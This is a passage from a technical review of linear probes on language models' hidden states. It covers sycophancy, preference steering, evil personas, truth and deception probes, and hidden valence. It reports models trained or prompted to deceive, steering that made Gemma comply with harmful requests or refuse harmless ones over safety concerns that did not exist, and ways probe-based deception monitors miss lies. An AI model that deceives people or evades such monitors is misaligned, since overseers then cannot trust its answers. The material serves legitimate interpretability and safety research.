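The best regression explained 74% of the variation in the model's leaning between two particular answers. In the tsunami example, this leaning falls from 5.4 to −2.4 at the sentence where the model brings up the user's village. The regression therefore gives more information than a flag for deference would. But it predicts the leaning under pressure, not what the leaning would have been without pressure. The leaning can also be measured from the output without a probe, because Duszenko obtained the probabilities by adding "the answer is" to the unfinished reasoning and scoring each option.

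Deference built up gradually during the reasoning, so in such models a probe on the last token of the prompt would be too early to detect it.

These probes are sensitive to how the user applies pressure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Without retraining, the probe worked on new questions, close paraphrases and a new dataset. When the user instead objected after the answer or argued for the suggestion, the probe did no better than chance at its original threshold. It still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.82, so much of the failure came from using a threshold that didn't suit the new prompts.

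The simplest way to find out what a model would say without the user's opinion is to delete the opinion and ask again, as Hassani and colleagues do for every question. A probe is worth using mainly where this is impossible. For example, a patient might describe symptoms and a suspected diagnosis in the same sentence, so that removing the opinion also removes facts the model needs. Researchers would have to train a probe for such cases on prompts where opinion and facts can be separated, then assume that it works where they can't.

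## Does the direction a probe reads drive the model's choices?

Every probe described so far predicts something, such as the right answer or the model's choice. As Levinstein and Herrmann argued, accurate prediction doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's choices change.

### Steering and removal

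Steering adds some amount c of the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. With ŵ for the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, the new state is

h + c ŵ

Removal takes away whatever part of the state lies along the direction, so that every input gets the same score from the probe:

h − (ŵ · h) ŵ

Steering tests whether the direction can change a choice, and removal tests whether the model needs it to make one.

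Both tests would come out negative in the earlier worked example, where the final hidden state was (2, −1, 0.5), the answer direction was (1, 0.5, 0) and the probe's weights were (−0.5, 1, 1). Removing the probe's direction changes the state to about (1.67, −0.33, 1.17) and reduces the probe's output to its offset, 0.8. The logit margin stays at 1.5, and steering any distance along the probe's direction would also leave it there, because that direction is perpendicular to the answer direction. A probe like this could be right about every question even though the direction it reads has no influence on the model's answers.

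At the final layer, we can calculate whether the direction a probe reads drives the model's choices, but at earlier layers we need an experiment to find out, because later layers can turn a difference along almost any direction into a difference along the answer direction.

Both tests can mislead. A strong push along the probe's direction can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so its reaction may reveal little about how it normally chooses. Removing the direction can have no effect because the model stores the same information along several directions. Researchers therefore compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same size to see how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

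### A choice probe that steers Gemma

Gilg and colleagues applied both tests to their choice probe. The 6,000 tasks used to estimate its utilities came from five public collections, which include real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. On held-out tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the team held out each of 14 topics in turn and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. The comparison probe on a text encoder trailed the choice probe by a wider margin on the held-out topics.

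Under one definition, a direction is evaluative if it predicts what the model prefers, its reading of a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it changes what the model chooses.

To test the second condition, they added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. Changes in the probe's score for tasks on that subject correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose them. A subtler version used a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence differed between conditions, expressing either fascination or boredom with some interest. When the two conditions were compared, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. The task stayed the same, so its content can't explain the change. But the probe could still be detecting a description of the context,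 such as "the person described here likes cheese", without the model itself valuing the task.

Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task at layer 23 and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As the steering strength went from −6% to +6% of the average size of a hidden state, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The result also held when one task was harmful and the other benign. Steering a single task had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, it was much easier to make Gemma less likely to choose a task than more likely, perhaps because most everyday tasks already score highly.

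The team chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, which would be a problem for a small effect but hardly matters for one this large. A bigger reason for caution is that the result has changed so much. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, found that steering shifted Gemma's choices by only about 17%, even on pairs where it had been undecided. That report used a probe from layer 31. The later experiments found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, although the probe predicts best at layer 32. The choice of layer may therefore account for much of the difference, and anyone who tested only the layer with the best predictions could easily conclude that a direction has little influence.

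Qwen's probe predicts preferences accurately, and better than Gemma's, but steering has not shown that the direction it reads drives the model's choices. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest change in choice was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not produce a clear effect either. Gilg and colleagues suspect that steering at a single layer is less effective in Qwen because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components.

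In Gemma, removing the direction from every token left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where steering had worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 97% unchanged. So steering along this direction can determine Gemma's choices even though the direction isn't necessary for making them.

Gilg and colleagues think that the computation behind a choice is spread over many other directions. Some evidence comes from repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction from the hidden states before fitting the next. Accuracy barely fell on topics the probes were trained on, but on left-out topics it collapsed after the first removal, which suggests that the later probes relied on features of particular topics. The team also considers whether removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. That is hard to reconcile with the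 results for random directions, since removing one of those is just as small a change and had more effect.

### Copying a real hidden state

Steering pushes the model into an artificial state. Gilg and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by copying a state that Gemma had produced. They showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order and saved the hidden state at the marker that closes the user's turn, where the probe also reads. They then showed the same pair in the other order and pasted in the saved state. If the state contains the choice, Gemma should pick the task it would otherwise have rejected.

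Copying the state at a single layer reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, but had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 on. The probe continues to predict preferences well beyond layer 35, even though changing the state at the position it reads no longer affects the choice. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still uses what the probe finds there.

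The copied state partly encodes which slot to choose, regardless of the task in it. When the team copied states at all layers into prompts with the same two tasks, 84% of choices switched. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, 31% still switched to the slot that the copied state favoured, though Gemma had no reason to prefer the new task in that slot. The remaining 53 percentage points depended on the preferred task being one of the options.

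### The evil persona

A language model can play characters with very different preferences. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt describing Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and fitted new utilities to the choices it made in that role. These utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. The team then applied the assistant's probe, unchanged, to hidden states produced under the evil prompt. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. If the probe detected only what the assistant would like, this correlation should have been negative too.

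That is a weak correlation, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the persona's utilities, but it is more convincing as part of a pattern. Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of seven characters, the assistant and six personas, and tested each probe on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new character's preferences better than the original character's preferences did. Still, the evil persona's result seems sensitive to how the experiment is done. The earlier report also tested a Damien Kross persona, using other tasks and a slightly different layer and token position, and found a correlation of −0.16.

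The reversed scores for harmful and benign tasks come from a separate test. The team took 500 harmful requests, had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic, and added a compliant reply to each request. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the reply. Harmful conversations scored 4.52 points below benign ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. For a probe on the text encoder, the difference between harmful and benign scores went from −3.23 to −1.01, so the text alone accounted for some of the shift but not the reversal.

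This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil prompt only shrank the difference. The text encoder is a fairly demanding comparison, because its score for true and false statements did reverse when the prompt told the model to lie.

Steering with the assistant's direction also worked under all six personas. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 5% to about 95%.

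### Preference or compliance?

These results could also mean that the direction tracks what the persona prompt calls for. The evil prompt tells Gemma to enjoy harm, so such a direction would also favour harmful tasks. Some of the steering results closely fit this reading. When Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma what makes a meaningful life, it refused to speak as Damien Kross, but with positive steering it played the part enthusiastically. A language model rated how evil the replies were, and positive steering raised the ratings from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona, while those for the default assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale.

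Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a persona act against its prompt. When they steered the evil persona towards a benign task, it chose that task. Stronger compliance with the prompt should have pushed it towards the harmful one. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn made little difference. The probability of choosing the steered task then ranged from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the persona and the tasks were in the same message.

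Other test prompts didn't determine the model's choice. For example, if the model is told that it loves maths and hates cheese, it's unclear whether it should choose a maths problem about cheese. The probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices, at 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the test. Eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B got their characters from fine-tuning, so they had no persona prompt to comply with. A probe fitted on the ordinary Llama model predicted each version's preferences better than the ordinary model's utilities did.

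Steering along the direction also affects the default assistant, which has no persona prompt. Positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering either way could also make it refuse harmless requests. Under negative steering it cited safety concerns that didn't exist, and under positive steering it sometimes called a request beneath it.

These results make it unlikely that the direction measures only obedience to a persona prompt, but it could still mark a task as the thing to do next, for whatever reason. Adding the direction to a task's tokens would then make any persona choose that task, whether or not it fitted the prompt. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that instruction following or a task's prominence in its context might still explain some of the findings. The distinction between such a mark and a preference may not matter much for predicting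 choices, but it matters a great deal for any claim that the model likes the task.

### No sign of a single preference beneath the personas

One popular view is that a single underlying agent plays all of a language model's personas. If that agent had preferences of its own, a probe might detect them whichever persona was active. A gap between the probe's reading and the persona's answer would then show that the agent's preferences differ from the ones the persona expresses.

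Gilg and colleagues found that probes fitted on one persona and applied to another were mostly biased towards the persona they had been fitted on, with no clear sign of a bias towards the default assistant. Across pairs of personas that excluded the assistant, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the preferences of the persona used for fitting, but only 0.375 with those of the assistant. After the researchers accounted for both personas in each pair, the remaining pattern in the predictions resembled the mathematician persona slightly more than the assistant.

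Personas share some of their internal representation of preference. With 2,000 training tasks in total, fitting a probe on four personas instead of one raised its average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. But when the team fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between the original and fine-tuned models, with correlations of −0.10 one way and 0.05 the other. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that representations of traits such as assertiveness also depend on the persona, and cautions that probes and steering directions may work less well for personas other than the standard assistant.

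We therefore can't assume that a probe fitted on the default assistant shows what the model "really" prefers while it plays another character. If the probe disagrees with an evil persona's choice, the most likely explanation is that the probe's scores are still biased towards the assistant's preferences.

### Truth probes that the answer bypasses

Personas can also change what a truth probe detects. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families with the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true under the persona.

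A persona apparently changes the probe's reading and the model's answer by largely separate routes. If it changed the answer mainly by changing what the model represents as true, removing the truth directions should remove most of its effect. Ghosh found that removing them reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods the model affirms from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would lower the share only to about 57%.

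The probe's position doesn't explain this. Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing its direction reduced the effect by only 1% to 18%. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, installed the persona.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and that caution seems right. Removing a direction also left Gemma's choices intact, even though steering along that direction could control them almost completely. A model that holds several copies of the same information would be unaffected by Ghosh's removal test, so the result is stronger evidence that the model doesn't rely on one direction than that represented truth plays no role.

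If a model affirms a falsehood while using a persona and the probe's score also moves towards "true", the output and the probe may agree. A monitor that looks only for gaps between them could then miss a false answer that the model would have rejected without the persona.

### Reporting a preference and acting on it

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that changes a model's description of itself as cautious also changes its behaviour. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for growing rewards and risks losing them by going too far. They measured self-report with one questionnaire on personality and another on willingness to take risks.

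The researchers built steering directions from four kinds of material and added each direction to the same layers during the tasks and the questionnaires. The table gives each kind's typical effect, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
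|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 33.4 on the risk questionnaire, 6.9 on the personality questionnaire |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from the models' own choices changed how they gambled but not what they reported about themselves, while directions from personality descriptions changed only the self-reports. One of the choice-based methods was a logistic probe, so this is further evidence that a probe trained on choices can find a direction that controls behaviour. However, a direction fitted to choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it did not control a general appetite for risk.

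Task instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from superficial cues. In the card game, for example, the instruction to take risks is to flip as many cards as possible. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions for twelve such cues, including words for quantities, and removed them from the steering direction. Only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it could no longer be distinguished from that of random directions. For the directions based on the models' own choices, 74% of the effect remained.

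The directions that affect behaviour and those that affect self-report were nearly perpendicular, and removing the components they shared preserved 92% to 102% of the effects. But perpendicular directions can still affect the same later computation. Removing the task-instruction components from the choice-based steering direction before adding it preserved 92% of its effect on behaviour, while removing such components from the hidden states at every layer and token preserved only 40%. The angle between two directions at one layer is therefore limited evidence of whether the model uses them separately.

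Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that increases risk-taking with one that increases self-reported risk-taking. Actual and reported risk-taking then moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Combining directions can therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks. The experiments covered single decisions by fairly small models, and producing the mismatch requires altering the models' hidden states. Even so, a probe fitted to a model's self-reports is a poor substitute for one fitted to its choices.

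AI companies have begun to use probes alongside models' self-reports and choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers interviews with the model, its task preferences, and emotion probes, which detect internal representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic applied the probes to questions about the model's circumstances. Emotion probes are not fitted to choices or self-reports, so it would be informative if their readings agreed with the model's task preferences. That agreement would still be a correlation, and the model might choose the same tasks without the emotion representations.

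### Hidden valence and later choices

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) causally tests this kind of representation. Valence means how good or bad a state is. Berg and Kaiser built a valence direction by averaging hidden states over short passages about positive states, such as relief, and subtracting the average for negative states, such as dread. They then tested whether steering the model along this direction at one point in a conversation changes a choice it makes later, after the steering has stopped.

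The model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and writes a few sentences about each visit. At the end it chooses where to continue. If steering is on during the visits to one zone, the model describes that zone more positively or negatively, so its later choice might just reflect those descriptions. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering, then applied steering only while the model reread the passages about one zone.

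This works because a model saves intermediate results for every token it has read and uses them when it processes later tokens. The store of these results is known as the key-value cache. Berg and Kaiser produced two caches for exactly the same text, one with steering and one without, and compared the resulting choices. With S for the steered zone and U for the other, they measured

m = log P(S) − log P(U)

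and subtracted its value under the unsteered cache from its value under the steered one. Any difference has to come from the hidden computation, because every visible word is the same.

More positive steering made OLMo-2-32B favour the steered zone more, while random directions had much smaller effects. The result held in five of the seven open models tested, but not in Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-32B. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in those five models, as expected if the direction carries valence rather than just making a zone more prominent. Most models largely kept their ability to repeat the original passages under steering, so a loss of factual memory doesn't explain their choices.

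It is less clear that the models were acting on a state of their own. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages to describe visits by a woman called Maya. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering during its own, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08. Steering also changed the models' predictions of what someone who had visited neither zone would choose. The valence seems to become a general property of the zone.

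Another experiment gave OLMo-2-32B tools for applying or removing the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It did not apply positive steering significantly more often than it used the tool when there was no steering. In one conversation it called the removal tool while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. But this experiment did not hold the text fixed, so the model may have been reacting to the gloomy passages it had just written.

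Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training. Hidden valence had almost no effect on the base model's choices. The visible descriptions had little effect either, so the base model may simply have been bad at answering the question. The effect of hidden valence was still small after fine-tuning on example replies, and most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, so a probe along it could have given much the same reading before and after the training that made it affect the model's choices.

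## Does a probe keep its meaning when the prompt changes?

Researchers often fit a probe under one prompt and apply it under another. For example, they might fit it on neutral questions, then add an instruction to please the user, to see whether the instruction changes what the model internally favours or only what it writes. The probe's score could change for several reasons. The new prompt changes the hidden states, and it also changes the probe if the researcher refits it. It can also change what the labels stand for, so that a probe for the true answer under one prompt is a probe for something else under another.

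The first two effects can be written down. With 1 for the old prompt and 2 for the new one, a refitted probe's score for the same question changes by

s₂ − s₁ = w₁ · (h₂ − h₁) + (w₂ − w₁) · h₂ + (b₂ − b₁)

The first term comes from the hidden states and the other two come from refitting, so only the first remains when the probe is frozen. The formula doesn't include the meaning of the labels, so comparing scores can't show whether that meaning has changed.

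### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu's secret-bit game isolates the problem with labels. In the game, a model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and sets a code for the answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

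Every trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer the model is supposed to give. The two are equal in trials with allies and opposite in trials with rivals. If a probe is trained only on ally trials, training it to predict the true bit produces exactly the same probe as training it to predict the prescribed answer, because the labels are identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The probe may classify new ally trials perfectly, but its training doesn't determine whether it detects the true bit or the prescribed answer.

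On rival trials, its two AUROCs must add up to one. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial with a true bit of 1, and s₀ the score of one with a true bit of 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

A_truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the rival trials with a true bit of 0, which gives

A_prescribed = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

One score must be higher than the other or the two must be equal, so the probabilities of these outcomes add up to one, and so do the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed this in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but that only checks the code, since the result follows from the labels. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, so a truth probe that scores far below chance is not evidence that the model has hidden or lost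 the truth.

A toy example shows what can tip the probe one way or the other. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, t and k × a, where t is the true bit, a is the prescribed answer (both written as 1 or −1), and k is how strongly the state carries the answer. The ally trials have the states (1, k) and (−1, −k), and logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights sets w in proportion to (1, k). A rival trial has the state (t, −kt), so its score is proportional to

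t × (1 − k²)

The probe ranks rival trials by the truth if k is below 1 and backwards if k is above 1. Both cases have the same labels, and the probe has perfect accuracy on ally trials in both.

Real hidden states are more complicated, but this would explain why inversion tends to appear late in the network, where the model is close to giving its answer. In Jayabahu's main comparison, every model whose probe inverted at the final layer had an earlier layer where the same kind of probe ranked rival trials perfectly.

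### Adding rival trials

The main example was a version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu had trained with rewards until it deceived rivals on every trial tested. At the final layer, truth probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, which Jayabahu calls mixed fitting, reached 1.000 in all three runs using the same hidden states.

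A prompt alone can produce nearly the same result. Without reward training on the game, Gemma-2-9B prompted to deceive rivals gave AUROCs of 0.015 and 1.000, and Qwen2.5-14B gave 0.019 and 1.000.

In the toy example, mixed fitting would move w to (1, 0), because the prescribed answer would no longer predict the label. The real probes' two directions were about 54 to 58 degrees apart at the final layer of four reward-trained models. A reversed sign alone would put them 180 degrees apart.

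But mixed fitting also had the advantage of using 700 examples instead of about 350, including rival trials labelled with the true bit. The experiment shows that the true bit is still linearly decodable. Because Jayabahu did not compare the methods with equal amounts of data, it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying might not have any labelled lies to add to the training data.

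Probes don't always invert on rival trials either. Two reward-trained models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true bit, and their ally-only probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Because their answers didn't depend on the bit, both models deceived rivals about half the time. Splitting the deception rate by the true bit distinguishes this pattern from half-learned deception. One of the models was always truthful when the bit was 1 and never when it was 0.

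The main reservation about the word "truth" is that the system prompt states the bit, so a mixed probe may simply detect a copy of that part of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built another version in which the model has to infer the bit. One prompt describes two queues, with 74 and 21 items, and sets the bit to 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could decode a stated bit by layer 4. With an inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24, so it was probably not just detecting a copied token. But the instructed model deceived rivals only about half the time in this version, and three attempts to train reliable deception with rewards failed. Only the stated-bit version has produced both a model that always deceives rivals and a probe that is almost perfectly inverted.

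In the instructed Gemma model, steering along the ally-only direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% when the true bit was 1. Steering along the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The mixed direction measures truth better but had less influence on the answer, as we would expect if the ally-only direction partly encodes the answer. Other explanations remain possible because steering pushed every trial the same way, whatever its true bit.

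### One frozen probe and fourteen refitted ones

A probe fitted only on ally trials can follow either label, so refitting it for each prompt can give different results even if the information in the hidden states stays the same. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction on how to treat rivals, ranging from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value is wise to a demand to lie every time. All versions went to the same Llama-3.1-8B model, and all probes read its final layer. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one version, froze it, and compared it under each of the other 14 with a probe refitted on that version's ally trials.

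| Measure on rival trials | Refitted probes | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range of AUROC across the 14 prompts | 0.080–1.000 | 0.875–1.000 |
| Median difference in AUROC between prompts with similar deception rates | 0.335 | 0.025 |

The refitted probe scored lowest under the prompt discussed earlier, where the frozen probe scored 0.986. Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread in refitted scores. Under two of the prompts, the model deceived rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

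The hidden states did change with the wording. At the final layer, the average change was 24% of the original state's size on ally trials and 36% on rival trials. A frozen probe's AUROC can stay high despite large changes if they are mostly perpendicular to the probe's direction or shift all the scores equally. A uniform shift can still put scores on the wrong side of the threshold, which might be why the frozen probe's accuracy on ally trials fell as low as 79% under some prompts.

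Freezing does not protect a probe from perfect aliasing, though. The frozen probe's training labels were just as ambiguous as those of the refitted probes. It happened to rank rival trials correctly under its original prompt, with an AUROC of 0.998, and kept doing so under the others. If Jayabahu had frozen the probe from the prompt that gave an AUROC of 0.080, it might have ranked rival trials backwards under most of the prompts, and the results would have looked just as consistent. We don't know whether this would have happened, because the experiment used only one reference prompt.

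In another test, frozen probes did worse than refitted ones. Jayabahu took mixed-fit directions from the game with a stated bit and applied them unchanged to the game with an inferred bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell to 0.282 at layer 32, whereas probes refitted on the inferred bit had reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two kinds of probe were scored on different sets of trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The inferred bit was decodable, but not along the old direction. This also casts doubt on calling the old direction a truth direction, since a general truth direction should have worked for both kinds of bit.

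Transfer worked better when the training examples were more varied. Jayabahu fitted a probe on inferred-bit prompts that used both "more than" and "fewer than" rules, then froze it and tested it on new templates with other subjects and wording. From layer 28 onwards, its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. When the training prompts used only "more than", the true bit always matched which of the two numbers was larger, so the probe could have learned either one. Under the flipped rule, the frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, although it recovered in later layers. The ally trials have the same ambiguity, but this case doesn't involve deception.

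### Probes fitted to instructions

Many deception probes get their labels from the prompt. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed an influential version in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They inserted a factual statement as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model had received. The probe used every token of the reply except the last five. It transferred well to more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs that Jayabahu reports as 0.96 to 0.999.

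That success needs careful interpretation because the label "the instruction was deceptive" isn't the same as "the model lied". Jayabahu derives how often they agree when a model writes its own answers. Let d_honest be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive the share under the deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie, the labels agree at a rate of

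½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

The more reliably a model follows instructions, the harder it is to tell whether a probe detects the instruction to lie or the lie itself. In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% of the time under the deceptive one, so the labels for instruction and behavior agreed on 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions perfectly, so its labels agreed on every trial, and no probe fitted to those trials could have distinguished the two labels.

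Inserted replies have the opposite problem. If the same statement follows both instructions, its truth doesn't help predict the label, so the probe learns to detect the instruction, not whether the statement is false.

Detecting the instruction does not reliably detect the lie. Jayabahu fitted instruction probes on four wordings of the instructions and tested them on a fifth. With two different wordings held out, the probes still recognised the deceptive instruction at the final layer, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.867. When used to find the trials on which the model had actually obeyed and lied, they had AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080. (The other three wordings produced too little disobedience for a useful test.)

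Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of instructions affects a probe's performance. They fitted 2,000 probes, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the method of selecting tokens. They evaluated all the probes on the same examples, so differences in the results come from the probes and not the test prompts. The table gives the share of the variation in AUROC that each choice explained.

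| What varied | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Selection of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, not particular content. But the comparison was likely to favour the instructions, because they define the label, while each fact appears under both labels and so can't help predict either. The results do show that two "deception probes" can behave very differently because of a sentence in their training prompts.

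Some of these differences were large. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, a probe fitted with the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.374 on Gemma-2-9B, while one whose instructions described lying under pressure reached 0.697. The default probe averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best deception type for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the team made the choice after seeing the results. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

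The default probe also flagged harmless fiction and some truthful answers. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson who has to protect an aircraft maker's reputation, but answers truthfully when a customer asks about a software fault. The probe marks this answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe partly measures whether the model is doing what the prompt asks.

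### Truth or compliance?

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this by making compliance and truth point in opposite directions. For example, a prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, which breaks the formatting rule, while a wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. In Llama 3.3 70B, almost every earlier probe they tested scored below chance, usually with an AUROC under 0.2. The only exception tended to be reversed on the other tests.

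Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe scored 0.170 on this test. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues used the probe to separate correct answers given by the ordinary assistant from false ones given by personas such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC was 0.862 when each kind of answer came with its own system prompt, but fell to 0.438 when the team placed both kinds under the persona's prompt. At least part of the original performance must have come from the difference between the system prompts.

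Their solution resembles mixed fitting. They added questions with system prompts that require the wrong answer to a training set of true and false statements. They inserted both possible answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct, so the true answer in these examples violates the system prompt. The new probe scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on the bracket test. A similar probe trained on fewer topics and without the added questions scored 0.885 and 0.105.

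The perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising because the team designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. The improvement with persona prompts is better evidence that the method works more broadly. But the approach depends on knowing which labels to separate. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" passed the bracket test and two others almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounding features they haven't identified.

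### An instruction to answer incorrectly

The difference between the truth and the answer a prompt calls for also matters in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Models classified statements as true or false under a prompt to be honest, a neutral prompt, and a prompt to assess the statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% with the honest prompt to 10% with the deceptive one.

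Long and colleagues fitted a new probe for each prompt, using the answer the prompt called for as the label. The probes performed well under all three prompts. The team interprets this as evidence that the model preserves the factual signal and changes only its answer in later layers.

High accuracy from a probe refitted under the deceptive prompt can't show whether the model represents the truth, its planned answer, or both. That prompt prescribes "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, so reversing the signs of the probe's weights and bias turns a probe for the prescribed answer into an equally accurate probe for the truth. Reusing the probe from the honest prompt without refitting it would have been more informative. Under the deceptive prompt, it should score true statements above false ones if it follows truth, and below them if it follows the planned answer.

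Long and colleagues also examined the hidden states more directly, using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The average features under the honest and neutral prompts were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Under the deceptive prompt, the similarity to the honest prompt fell sharply between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. The deceptive instruction clearly changes the hidden states, but some of the change may come from its unusual wording or from being told to give incorrect answers, rather than from a change in how the model represents the statements.

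### What a conversation changes

Fitting a probe on several kinds of prompt works only for the differences that the training data cover. Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with no earlier conversation in the prompt (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones.

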